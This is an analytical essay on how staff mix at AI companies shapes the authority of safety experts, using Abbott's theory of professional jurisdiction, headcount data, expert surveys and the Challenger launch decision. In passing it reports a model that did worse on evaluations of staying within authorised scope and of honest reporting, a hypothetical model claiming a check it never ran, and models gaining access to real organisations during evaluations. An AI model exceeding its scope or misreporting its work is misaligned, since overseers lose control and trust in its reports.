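# Workforce composition and the standing of safety expertise inside AI companies

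## Staff mix, standing and professional jurisdiction

OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies that develop large AI models began as research laboratories. Most of their early employees were researchers, who look for new methods and results, including ways to make models more capable. When the companies began selling their models, they hired product engineers, who build, ship and run what customers use, as well as sales, legal and support staff. They also employ safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's systems, whatever their training. A company's staff mix is the share of its workforce in each of these groups. Sociologists have spent decades studying versions of the question of whether staff mix affects how an organisation judges risk, in hospitals, law firms and university laboratories.

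An AI company may have to decide whether to release a model that trial users like and customers are waiting for, but that its safety staff have doubts about. OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026 and chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex from the following month, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, one on staying within authorised scope and one on how it reported its actions.

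The doubts prevailed that time, but an outsider can infer little from this about the standing of OpenAI's safety staff, meaning how far their judgment binds others. Executives would have made the same announcement whether they happened to agree with the safety staff or had to obey them.

### From training to sign-off

The details of a launch decision vary by company, but OpenAI has published enough about its procedure to serve as an outline. After researchers train a model, safety staff run evaluations, which test what it can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, lists four severe risks to look for: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. It describes three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation, where the company's approach is still exploratory.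 A model in the second weapons tier, for instance, can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

OpenAI treats scores as proxies and also considers evidence from outside testers, consultations and red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. It describes the finding as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the model has crossed a threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company concluded its Astra model, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level the company labels Critical, so it needed stronger safeguards.

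Some risk remains after any safeguard, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Similar judgments come up well before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

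The main occupations are all involved at each of these points. Researchers know how training produced the model and what might change it. Product engineers build the service around it and often run A/B tests, in which the company gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. Safety staff run or commission the evaluations and put together the argument about risk. In practice these roles overlap. A researcher may write the best evaluation, and a product engineer may build the filter that the whole safety argument depends on.

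### Abbott's theory of jurisdiction

The standard account of how occupations divide up problems comes from the sociologist Andrew Abbott. *The System of Professions* (1988) compares professions in nineteenth- and twentieth-century England, France and America and treats them as a single system in which they compete for jurisdiction. Abbott defined jurisdiction as "the link between a profession and its work" (quoted in Carrigan, *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*). An occupation with jurisdiction has a recognised right to define a kind of problem and decide how to handle it.

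Abbott divided expert work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, quotes his book on how a profession uses its knowledge to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". The scheme fits a troubled launch quite well. Suppose a model claims in a test to have run a check that it never ran. A product engineer may classify this as a bug, infer that it is rare, and schedule a fix for the next version. A safety researcher may classify the same transcript as evidence that training has rewarded false reports, infer that the behaviour will appear in places nobody tested, and want to retrain the model. A lawyer may see a liability and ask for a disclaimer. Agreeing on a diagnosis settles most of the argument, because each diagnosis suggests only a few treatments.

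Abbott argues that abstract knowledge is what lets an occupation win such contests. Licences and ethics codes are not enough, since beauticians have licences and estate agents have ethics codes. An occupation with a system of abstract knowledge can redefine its problems and take over new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism and hyperactivity in children. An occupation without one declines with the technology it serves. Abbott's example is railway dispatchers, who might have outlived the railways' decline if they had generalised what they knew, since their central task now belongs to operations research. Safety staff at AI companies face a version of this problem, because someone who knows only how to run last year's tests has a weak claim to jurisdiction over next year's models. OpenAI's interest in the "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument used in other safety-critical industries,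 looks like an attempt to develop more general knowledge.

Occupations press their claims before the law, before public opinion and in the workplace. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, use Abbott's scheme to compare how countries let nurses prescribe. They note that claims can move from one setting to another. Abbott argued that professions in the United States first build power through public opinion and then obtain legal protection. Because full control is scarce, most contests end in a limited settlement, of which Abbott distinguished five kinds. The table gives his definitions as Kroezen and colleagues report them, with an invented launch decision as an example of each.

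| Settlement | Abbott's meaning | A launch decision on these terms |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One profession controls the task | Safety staff alone decide whether a model ships |
| Subordination | One profession controls the division of labour and others take places under it | Safety testers work to the instructions of product or research managers |
| Division of labour | Professions split the task into interdependent parts of equal rank | Safety staff rule on dangerous capabilities, product engineers on reliability, and a launch needs both |
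| Intellectual jurisdiction | One profession controls the knowledge but allows others to practise | Safety staff write the tests and thresholds, and product teams apply them |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One profession may interpret, buffer or partly modify what another does within its own domain | Safety staff comment and executives decide |
| Client differentiation | Different groups serve different clients | One team reviews models for the public and another reviews those for governments |

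Nurse prescribing can fall into different rows, depending on the country. In a few countries, nurses assess the patient and choose the medicine themselves, which Kroezen and colleagues count as full jurisdiction held equally with doctors. Elsewhere, a doctor makes the diagnosis and a nurse then prescribes, which is a division of labour. In a third arrangement, a team writes a protocol and nurses supply named medicines strictly within it, so the team keeps intellectual jurisdiction. The review also found that nurses appeared to gain wider rights where the motive for change was efficiency. If companies behave like health systems, a firm that moves risk review to its product teams to save time would tend to give them a good deal of authority over it as well.

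OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group formally has advisory jurisdiction, since it recommends and the leadership decides. Abbott ranked advisory jurisdiction as the weakest form of control. But if executives never reject a group's recommendations, those recommendations are as binding as orders, which is one reason the formal chart is a poor guide to who has control.

Abbott's other reason was that formal boundaries blur in the workplace, because people who work side by side learn each other's tasks. An experienced clerk does much of what the law reserves to a solicitor, and an experienced nurse quietly corrects a junior doctor. Abbott held that the ties between an occupation and its tasks gain or lose strength "in the processes of actual professional work". A product engineer who has been through ten launches knows roughly what the safety evaluations measure and may feel able to judge them. This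 overlap can spread good habits, but it can also leave safety staff without any question that is clearly theirs to answer.

The term "profession" fits AI safety staff only loosely, because they have no licence and little of the closed membership that doctors have, though Abbott's definition requires only an exclusive group that applies "somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases". The theory's limited power to predict is a harder problem. *The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's book written thirty years later, concludes that the theory can show where occupations will fight over jurisdiction but not who will win, because Abbott gave no way of weighing its many variables against one another.

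### Prestige and menial work

In an earlier article, from 1981, Abbott argued that professionals most admire the colleagues whose work is purest, meaning closest to the profession's abstract knowledge and furthest from the untidy circumstances of ordinary clients. A specialist who sees only referred cases, for example, outranks a family doctor who sees everyone.

Not all sociologists accept the purity thesis. *Work and honor in the law* compares it with the view that lawyers esteem service to socially powerful clients, and *Professional Impurities* argues that some kinds of impurity raise status, particularly where markets and bureaucracy shape professional work. An AI company could follow either pattern, and a tester with a list of unresolved problems would have low standing under both. If prestige comes from purity, researchers will admire fundamental work on how models learn and think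 less of reviewing next month's release. If it comes from serving powerful clients, they will admire whoever serves the biggest customers.

Low prestige need not mean low authority, however. Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold*, followed two groups of safety specialists at a large American research university over two years. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones. The groups had parallel legal mandates, similar qualifications and the same right to instruct researchers, and 71 laboratories dealt with both, so Huising could compare how the same researchers treated each. The groups differed in the work they kept for themselves. The biosafety officers reviewed experimental plans, ran training and inspected once a year, leaving waste collection and clean-up to contractors and the laboratories. The health physicists did everything, including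 menial tasks such as hauling waste, delivering supplies and wiping floors and sinks for contamination samples, so they were in each laboratory two or three times a month.

Dirty work taught the health physicists things that no document contained. One who had been at the university for forty years watched for tense laboratories, where people were close to publishing or making a discovery, because "that's when they make mistakes". The biosafety officers read *Cell* and the *Lancet* to keep up with the science and hoped that researchers would see them as peers. One of them gave the wrong answer when a graduate student asked how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioisotopes.

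It also earned them goodwill they could use later. At a meeting about moving several laboratories, the participants took seventy minutes to establish that the departments would have to hire outside technicians for the chemical and biological materials. The health physicist then settled the plan for the radioactive material in under five minutes. His group would survey, package and carry everything if the laboratories promised to stop using radioactive material two days before the move. A faculty member and the department's administrator thanked him afterwards. Huising argues that favours like this build relational authority, the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily.

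After a federal inspection unrelated to the biosafety officers or the health physicists, the university built a compliance system that its managers intended to affect both groups equally. Researchers grumbled about both in private but complained to the new managers only about the biosafety officers. The managers used these complaints to make the biosafety officers write down their procedures. Laboratory managers could then largely bypass the biosafety officers when setting up new laboratories, while the health physicists kept control of their work.

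A safety team at an AI company could draw the practical lesson that it should sit with the people who ship the product, help them fix things, and do the tedious parts of the review. But Huising measured complaints and control over work at one university, not accidents. The health physicists got along with researchers partly by letting minor problems go, and an outsider might wonder how often those problems were actually serious. Their demands were also easy to meet. Asking someone to lock a freezer or pause for two days is a much smaller request than asking a company to give up a launch that its customers expect.

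### Signs an outsider can check

Standing is easier to assert than to observe. In *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016) build on Abbott's concept of jurisdiction but argue that it lacks testable parameters, so they add six and score them from published reports on 31 European health systems. Their results also suggest that authority can't be inferred from staff mix alone. Sweden and Germany had almost the same number of nurses per doctor (2.9 and 3.0), but Swedish nurses had a high degree of professional autonomy, while German nurses worked under doctors' authority.

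A workable list of signs that safety staff have standing in an AI company covers access to evidence, the burden of proof, the power to stop work, the right to appeal, and control of time and computing power. Access to evidence is the most basic. Safety staff who can query the model, the training records and the user data themselves will know what to ask, while those who see a summary two days before launch are in the same position as biosafety officers who visit once a year.

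Companies may also differ in who carries the burden of proof. After an ambiguous test result, a company that requires safety staff to demonstrate a danger would launch the model, while one that requires developers to demonstrate that the danger is small would hold it back. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as past a capability threshold because it could not rule this out, which puts the burden on those who want to release the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this is a stated direction and not yet a settled practice.

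Stop authority, unlike a right to object, is the power to halt a launch or a training run unless a named person overrules the decision. If a launch can go ahead without the safety team's signature, the team's role is advisory, whatever its title. An appeal route matters most when management turns safety staff down. It helps if they can take a dispute past the executive who wants the launch, for instance to a board committee. Others can also use appeals against safety staff. At the university Huising studied, researchers went over the biosafety officers' heads, and the officers lost out as a result.

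Control of time and computing power is the least visible sign of safety staff's standing and perhaps the most telling, because safety work competes with other work for both. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. A company that gives up that much computing has backed its safety staff with something its other teams wanted. It has not given them that kind of backing if it praises them but leaves them to ask another department for machines.

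### How staff mix could change standing

The simplest way staff mix affects the standing of safety expertise is through headcount in meetings. If nine of the ten people at a launch meeting work on the product, the one safety specialist has to explain more, to people with less background, in the same half hour. Headcount probably matters most where a company decides by rough consensus. Where one executive signs off, it may hardly matter, and the executive's own background may matter a great deal.

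Staff mix also affects, more subtly, what people accept as evidence. Professions compete through their knowledge and how abstract it is, according to *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status*, another study of nurse prescribing. Product engineers rely on measurements from large samples of users. Safety evidence often consists of a dozen strange transcripts from an expert tester, or an argument about an attack that nobody has yet attempted. As more of a company's staff come to treat A/B tests as the standard for good evidence, the transcripts start to look like anecdotes. Yet a trial on a million users will reveal almost nothing about a harm that occurs once in a hundred million conversations, or one that falls on people who never used the product.

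Promotion works more slowly. The managers in a group's reporting line set its budget, pay and promotions, and they tend to reward what they recognise as achievement. Managers who rose by shipping products can see the value of a launch. When safety staff prevent a launch, there is no visible result, and if they were right, nobody will ever be certain of it. Ambitious people notice this and choose their work accordingly. Staff mix affects promotion only through who holds the senior posts, so a company could hire a thousand product engineers with little effect if safety staff kept a separate reporting line to the top.

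Release schedules also put pressure on safety testing. Customers plan around release dates, and a firm with many product teams has many dates that depend on one another, so a week's delay for extra testing disrupts more than it would in a laboratory that publishes when it is ready. The Decoder, covering the 2025 update of OpenAI's framework, mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Both could be true, since faster testing is not necessarily worse. Tight schedules do the most damage when combined with what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs because earlier ones did no harm.

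Hiring and departures change what a company's staff know and what they consider normal. The health physicists kept what Huising calls a "collective verbal dossier" on every laboratory, and that sort of knowledge is lost when the people who hold it leave. New employees also take the tolerances they find on arrival as normal. Departures are unlikely to be random, because the people most worried about a company's direction have the most reason to leave. When they do, the remaining staff are more content on average, even though nobody has changed their mind.

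That last mechanism makes cause and effect hard to separate. If safety staff leave because they have already lost influence, their falling share of the workforce is a result of lost standing, not its cause. A company that hires hundreds of product engineers has usually also taken investors' money and gained competitors, and either could put pressure on a launch decision even if the staff mix stayed the same. The most useful cases are those in which only one of these factors changed.

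### The rival view

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption, shared by all five mechanisms, that something is lost when researchers become a minority. Researchers make models more capable, and wanting a result can distort judgment just as wanting a sale can. In the laboratories that Huising observed, safety compliance was peripheral to daily life. Researchers hid their coffee cups in drawers and called the health physicists a "nuisance", and one faculty member introduced a specialist to the laboratory by saying he had come "to tell you about some bullshit". These were highly trained scientists who worked with pathogens and radioactive material, and they were the people most exposed to an accident.

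Product engineers bring habits that many laboratories lack. An engineer who runs a service for millions of people learns to release a change to a small share of users first, keep a way to undo it, monitor the system afterwards, have someone on call at night, and review failures. Research code seldom has to meet such standards, because it only needs to work once, for its author. On this view, a company with more product engineers might handle risk better, and its safety staff might find them more natural allies than the researchers.

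Events of 2026 lend this some support. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* noted that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which advanced models gained access to real organisations. These incidents happened during evaluations, not rushed product launches. The evidence is thin, though, because companies chose to disclose these incidents, and more failures should come to light in evaluations, where companies put models under pressure and watch them closely. Reliability practices also suit some dangers better than others. Releasing to 1% of users and rolling back works well for a fault that shows up quickly and does limited harm. It does little against a model that helps one person among that 1% make a weapon, or one that causes damage inside the company before any customer has used it.

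If staff mix erodes standing, safety staff at a company whose product side grows quickly should see evidence later, have less time with each model and find it harder to stop a launch, even if the reporting lines and the law stay the same. If the rival view is right, the company's incident handling should improve, and its worst failures should come from the research side, where staff have not adopted product discipline. AI companies are young and have had few launches that anyone can judge with confidence. Spaceflight, aviation and banking have had the same arguments between builders and checkers for much longer, and investigators there can compare each side's predictions with actual crashes and losses.

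## How the staff of AI companies has changed, and whether occupations judge risk differently

The argument about staff mix depends on the factual claim that AI companies now employ a different mix of people than they used to. Total headcounts are fairly easy to find, but figures for how many employees do each kind of work are much rougher. The best-known count of safety staff is one former employee's estimate from 2024.

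### Headcounts and newcomers

Anthropic's headcount is the best documented, because the company disclosed it in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before a public offering. The filing, dated 26 October, put the workforce at roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In 2023, Akash Pasricha wrote in The Information that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 since January, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770.

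Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources, two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plan, expected most of the new staff to work in product development, engineering, research and sales. That list doesn't mention safety, but it is weak evidence about safety hiring because it comes from a news story, its four categories are broad, and OpenAI may count safety staff under research.

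| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 | The Information |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | 770 | The Information |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | | EconoTimes |
| March 2026 | | about 4,500 | Tetley |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | | EconoTimes |
| End of 2026 (target) | | about 8,000 | Tetley |

It is unclear whether OpenAI is on course for its target. A chart of its leadership that The Information last updated in mid-July 2026 still gave roughly 4,500 employees. Hiring may have stalled, or the number may not have been updated. Published headcounts become outdated quickly at companies growing this fast. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave Anthropic's headcount as "more than 3,500" on 19 October, when the company already had one and a half times that many employees.

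When a company grows this fast, many of its staff are new. If OpenAI grows from 4,500 people to 8,000 in a year, at least 3,500 of them, or 44%, will have joined that year. The share will be higher if people leave, because the company will have to replace them to reach 8,000. If a tenth of the original 4,500 left, there would be 3,950 newcomers, or 49%. By the same calculation, at least 82% of Anthropic's September 2026 staff arrived after the end of 2024.

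The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). This is an outsider's guess, but the company's growth makes it plausible. Anthropic tripled in size over about a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's study of its own workforce. A company that triples in twelve months at a steady percentage rate was half its present size about seven and a half months ago, so at least half its employees have joined since then.

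Few of Anthropic's new technical staff are beginners. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which draws on employment records, calendars, internal messages, surveys and 17 long interviews, reports that junior people fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Hiring managers now give more weight to autonomy and judgment, and less to expertise in a technical field. This complicates the idea that new employees simply accept the risk tolerances they find on arrival. A graduate in a first job might do so, but an engineer with ten years at another technology company brings a firm idea of how much testing is enough, which could be stricter or looser than Anthropic's was when it employed 300 people.

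### What the new staff do

In the rough breakdown by function in Anthropic's study, technical teams fell from 61% of the workforce to 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告* (2026), another Chinese report on the study. The company explained that business departments naturally expand as a firm grows, and that coding tools now let non-technical employees build their own software.

If those shares match the headcounts at the end of 2024 and in September 2026, technical staff rose from about 570 to about 3,000, and everyone else from about 370 to about 2,300. That assumption can only be approximately right. The "technical" category also combines the two occupations that matter most here. It includes both someone testing a new training method and someone building the billing system, so the 56% would fit a company where researchers were half the staff or a twentieth of it.

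Job advertisements give a more detailed breakdown of the work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classified the roles that leading AI companies had open in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research accounted for 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The 21 openings in OpenAI's chip project made up 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, including roughly 50 in research and 200 in sales and related work.

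Many of the sales roles are for engineers. Jobs helping customers adopt AI, with titles such as Solutions Architect and Forward Deployed Engineer, rose from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's openings and from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's. These engineers are hard to classify as either researchers or product engineers. They are well placed to see how a model fails in a real office, but their job is to get the customer to use it more.

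Job openings are also an imperfect guide to who works at a company. One listing may produce ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, and a team with 20 openings may already be large or may not exist yet. A company with 1,000 researchers that advertises for 50 more, along with 200 salespeople, will still have a large research staff next year. Famous researchers may also be recruited directly, in which case postings understate research hiring. The postings are decent evidence that both companies were adding sales staff faster than researchers in early 2026, but they don't show what share of either company's staff were researchers.

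Headcount leaves out most of what Anthropic spends, including the computing power that safety staff need for their tests. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times the $3.152 billion it spent on personnel, EconoTimes reported from the filing. Those totals don't separate research from sales.

Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its staff, rising fourteenfold from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. Each launch was therefore worth far more to the company than a year earlier, which puts pressure on safety staff separately from any effect of staff mix. Pay makes the effect of staff mix even harder to isolate. Stock-based compensation accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase in Anthropic's personnel costs over the same period. Researchers and safety staff probably receive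 stock, as product engineers do, so a successful launch would make all of them richer.

### Why the split is hard to measure

Job titles don't help much in telling what kind of work staff do. OpenAI and Anthropic both give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". More specific titles can mislead. Denain and Hutcheson describe an opening at OpenAI for a "Research Engineer" who would get AI models running on a portable consumer device, which most people would call product engineering.

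Outsiders sometimes use public profiles to estimate the makeup of a company's staff. In a typical example, besthub.dev's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* sorts 1,680 résumés and puts 40.4% of positions in infrastructure, 28.3% in machine learning and 23.9% in backend services. Distributed systems, databases and security each get about 20%, bringing the total above 150%, so the categories must overlap. Reinforcement learning gets only 3.3%, perhaps because few people put it in a job title. The sample would cover less than a third of Anthropic's September 2026 workforce and excludes anyone without a public profile, so it can't show how many researchers the company has.

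Headcounts at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI can't be compared with Anthropic's without a good deal of adjustment, because they don't cover the same kinds of work. Google's existing sales organisation distributes Gemini, so even an exact headcount for Google DeepMind would leave out the people who sell its models, while Anthropic's headcount includes its salespeople. The same problem arises at Meta, where AI teams are part of a much larger advertising and social media business. At xAI, Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for people to produce or label training data, a job that other companies tend to outsource.

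Safety work is even harder to count, because it doesn't stay in one department. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that after OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024, some of the remaining members continued similar projects on other teams. A count of the safety department would have missed them. At Anthropic, a product design team wrote short pieces of text for the website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the team began using AI to write this text in the spring of 2026, then moved on to writing prompts and evaluations for Claude. Anyone who writes evaluations that test for harm is doing safety work, whatever their department. Such moves are becoming more common, and employees with at least a year at Anthropic were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025.

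AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, not counting agents that ran entirely by themselves. Software engineers' code submissions had risen fivefold in six months. A year earlier, an Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers had already found engineers succeeding at tasks beyond their normal expertise. One person may now supervise an agent that fixes a product fault, another that analyses an experiment and a third that writes a safety test. That person's occupation is hard to classify, and the share of human employees in each department is becoming a less reliable measure of who or what does the work.

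### A growing team with a shrinking share

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. That August he told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 were left. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record on safety.

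The count is one former employee's estimate, and it covers only people concerned with long-term risks, not the staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. It is also a poor guide to the OpenAI of 2026, which has hired thousands of people since. But it illustrates a weakness of staff mix as a measure. Thirty people were less than 4% of the 770 whom OpenAI employed in late 2023, and the fourteen who left were less than 2%. OpenAI could lose nearly half of its specialists in a subject without visibly changing its overall staff mix.

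A safety team can also grow while its share of the workforce falls. Suppose a company of 800 people, 100 of whom work on safety, grows to 4,500 and doubles the safety team to 200. The team's share falls from 12.5% to 4.4%. Executives can truthfully say that they doubled the investment in safety, even as critics correctly point out that the team's share fell by almost two-thirds.

Which side has the better argument depends on what the team does. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes roughly the same number of people whether the company employs 800 or 4,500, so a team of 200 can run more such tests than a team of 100. But if the team also has to know what everyone else is building, its smaller share of the staff is a problem. Each member used to have seven colleagues outside the team to keep up with and now has more than twenty-one. Huising's health physicists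 could hardly have kept up their regular visits if they had had three times as many laboratories to cover.

AI agents could make this much worse. If each of those colleagues also produces five times as much code, as Anthropic's engineers came to do within six months, the code per member of the safety team rises about fifteenfold. Safety staff can use agents to read code as well, but people still limit how fast the work goes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that waiting for people took up 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic's Claude sessions, and that even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents write. A safety team that has to make the final judgment itself will run into the same limit. For such work, output per safety reviewer is probably a better warning sign than the team's share of the payroll.

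### Surveys of experts

The mix of staff can matter through workload alone, as in that example. The more common worry is that, given the same evidence, product engineers would decide differently from researchers or safety staff. There is little direct evidence on whether they would.

For his 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew ideas from safety research, what they objected to in the field and how they reacted to its arguments. The answers clustered around two views, one of AI as a tool that people can control and the other of AI as an agent that they may not be able to control. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue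 some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

Knowing more about safety may make people worry more, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it, while those who find the subject silly don't. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these explanations, and 111 people are too few to divide into many occupations. Field's results do suggest that a background in AI doesn't guarantee knowledge of the safety literature. A launch meeting full of researchers might include very few people who had heard of its basic concepts.

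Researchers also disagree among themselves. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. But Goldman lists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the research leaders who considered such fears overblown. Because researchers are so divided, which ones a company employs may matter more than how many.

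In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared groups with different backgrounds more directly. Specialists in AI risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Months of argument, with rewards for persuading the other side, did little to close the gap. As with Field's survey, it is unclear whether the specialists gave higher estimates because they knew more or had become specialists because they were already worried.

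These surveys are limited evidence for the argument about staff mix because none was designed to compare product engineers with researchers. Grace and colleagues sampled people who publish papers, which many product engineers never do, and superforecasters aren't professional software developers. The surveys also asked mostly about AI in general and the distant future, while a launch decision is about one model and a particular set of test results. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might still refuse to release a model that gives deceptive reports about its work.

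AI companies could survey their staff to find out whether occupations judge risk differently. Anthropic already compares occupations on other subjects. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of its machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, compared with a fifth of its software engineering managers, according to 华尔街见闻. To compare judgments of risk, a company could show product engineers, researchers and safety staff the same evidence from a past launch, without the outcome, and ask whether they would have released the model.

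If the groups did disagree, the next question would be why. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the views considered reasonable inside a company are "shaped by what the majority thinks" and by people's incentives. Changing the mix of staff would affect the majority but might not change the incentives. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible, which researchers presumably feel as much as product engineers do.

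Because so many people change departments, Anthropic could ask the same employees again after they move. If product engineers become more cautious after six months on a safety team, temporary postings there would be an easy way to spread caution through the company. If their answers stay the same, making the company more cautious would require hiring different people.

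## NASA: engineers and safety staff before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers reviewed the same evidence about whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger and reached opposite conclusions. Challenger took off the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard. Many of those engineers and managers later had to explain themselves to a public inquiry, so the record is far better than any available for a launch decision at an AI company. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. In the decade before that accident, NASA had cut the shuttle workforce and handed much of the work to contractors, which makes Columbia the closest parallel in spaceflight to a change in staff mix.

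### The night before the Challenger launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Workers stacked each booster from steel segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. At ignition, the pressure inside the booster bent each joint open slightly, and a ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second to hold back the hot gas. Since 1982, NASA had classified the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

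Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared the problem to pushing a brick into a crack when you need a sponge. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F. Boisjoly had afterwards found blackened grease between them, a sign that hot gas had got past the first ring.

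The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony. At about 8:45, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began presenting their charts by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, gave their conclusion that NASA should not launch with O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joe Kilminster, for a formal recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch.

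NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by it, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April. People on the call pressed Boisjoly for numbers. He had none beyond the charts, although he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back.

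Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, and Thiokol stayed off the line for half an hour. In Utah, Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over the photographs and sketches again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four vice-presidents, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers. Kilminster went back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

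Lund explained in his testimony why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he realised only days later that the roles had switched. The engineers could not prove this. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have, because five of the joints held the next morning, and an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

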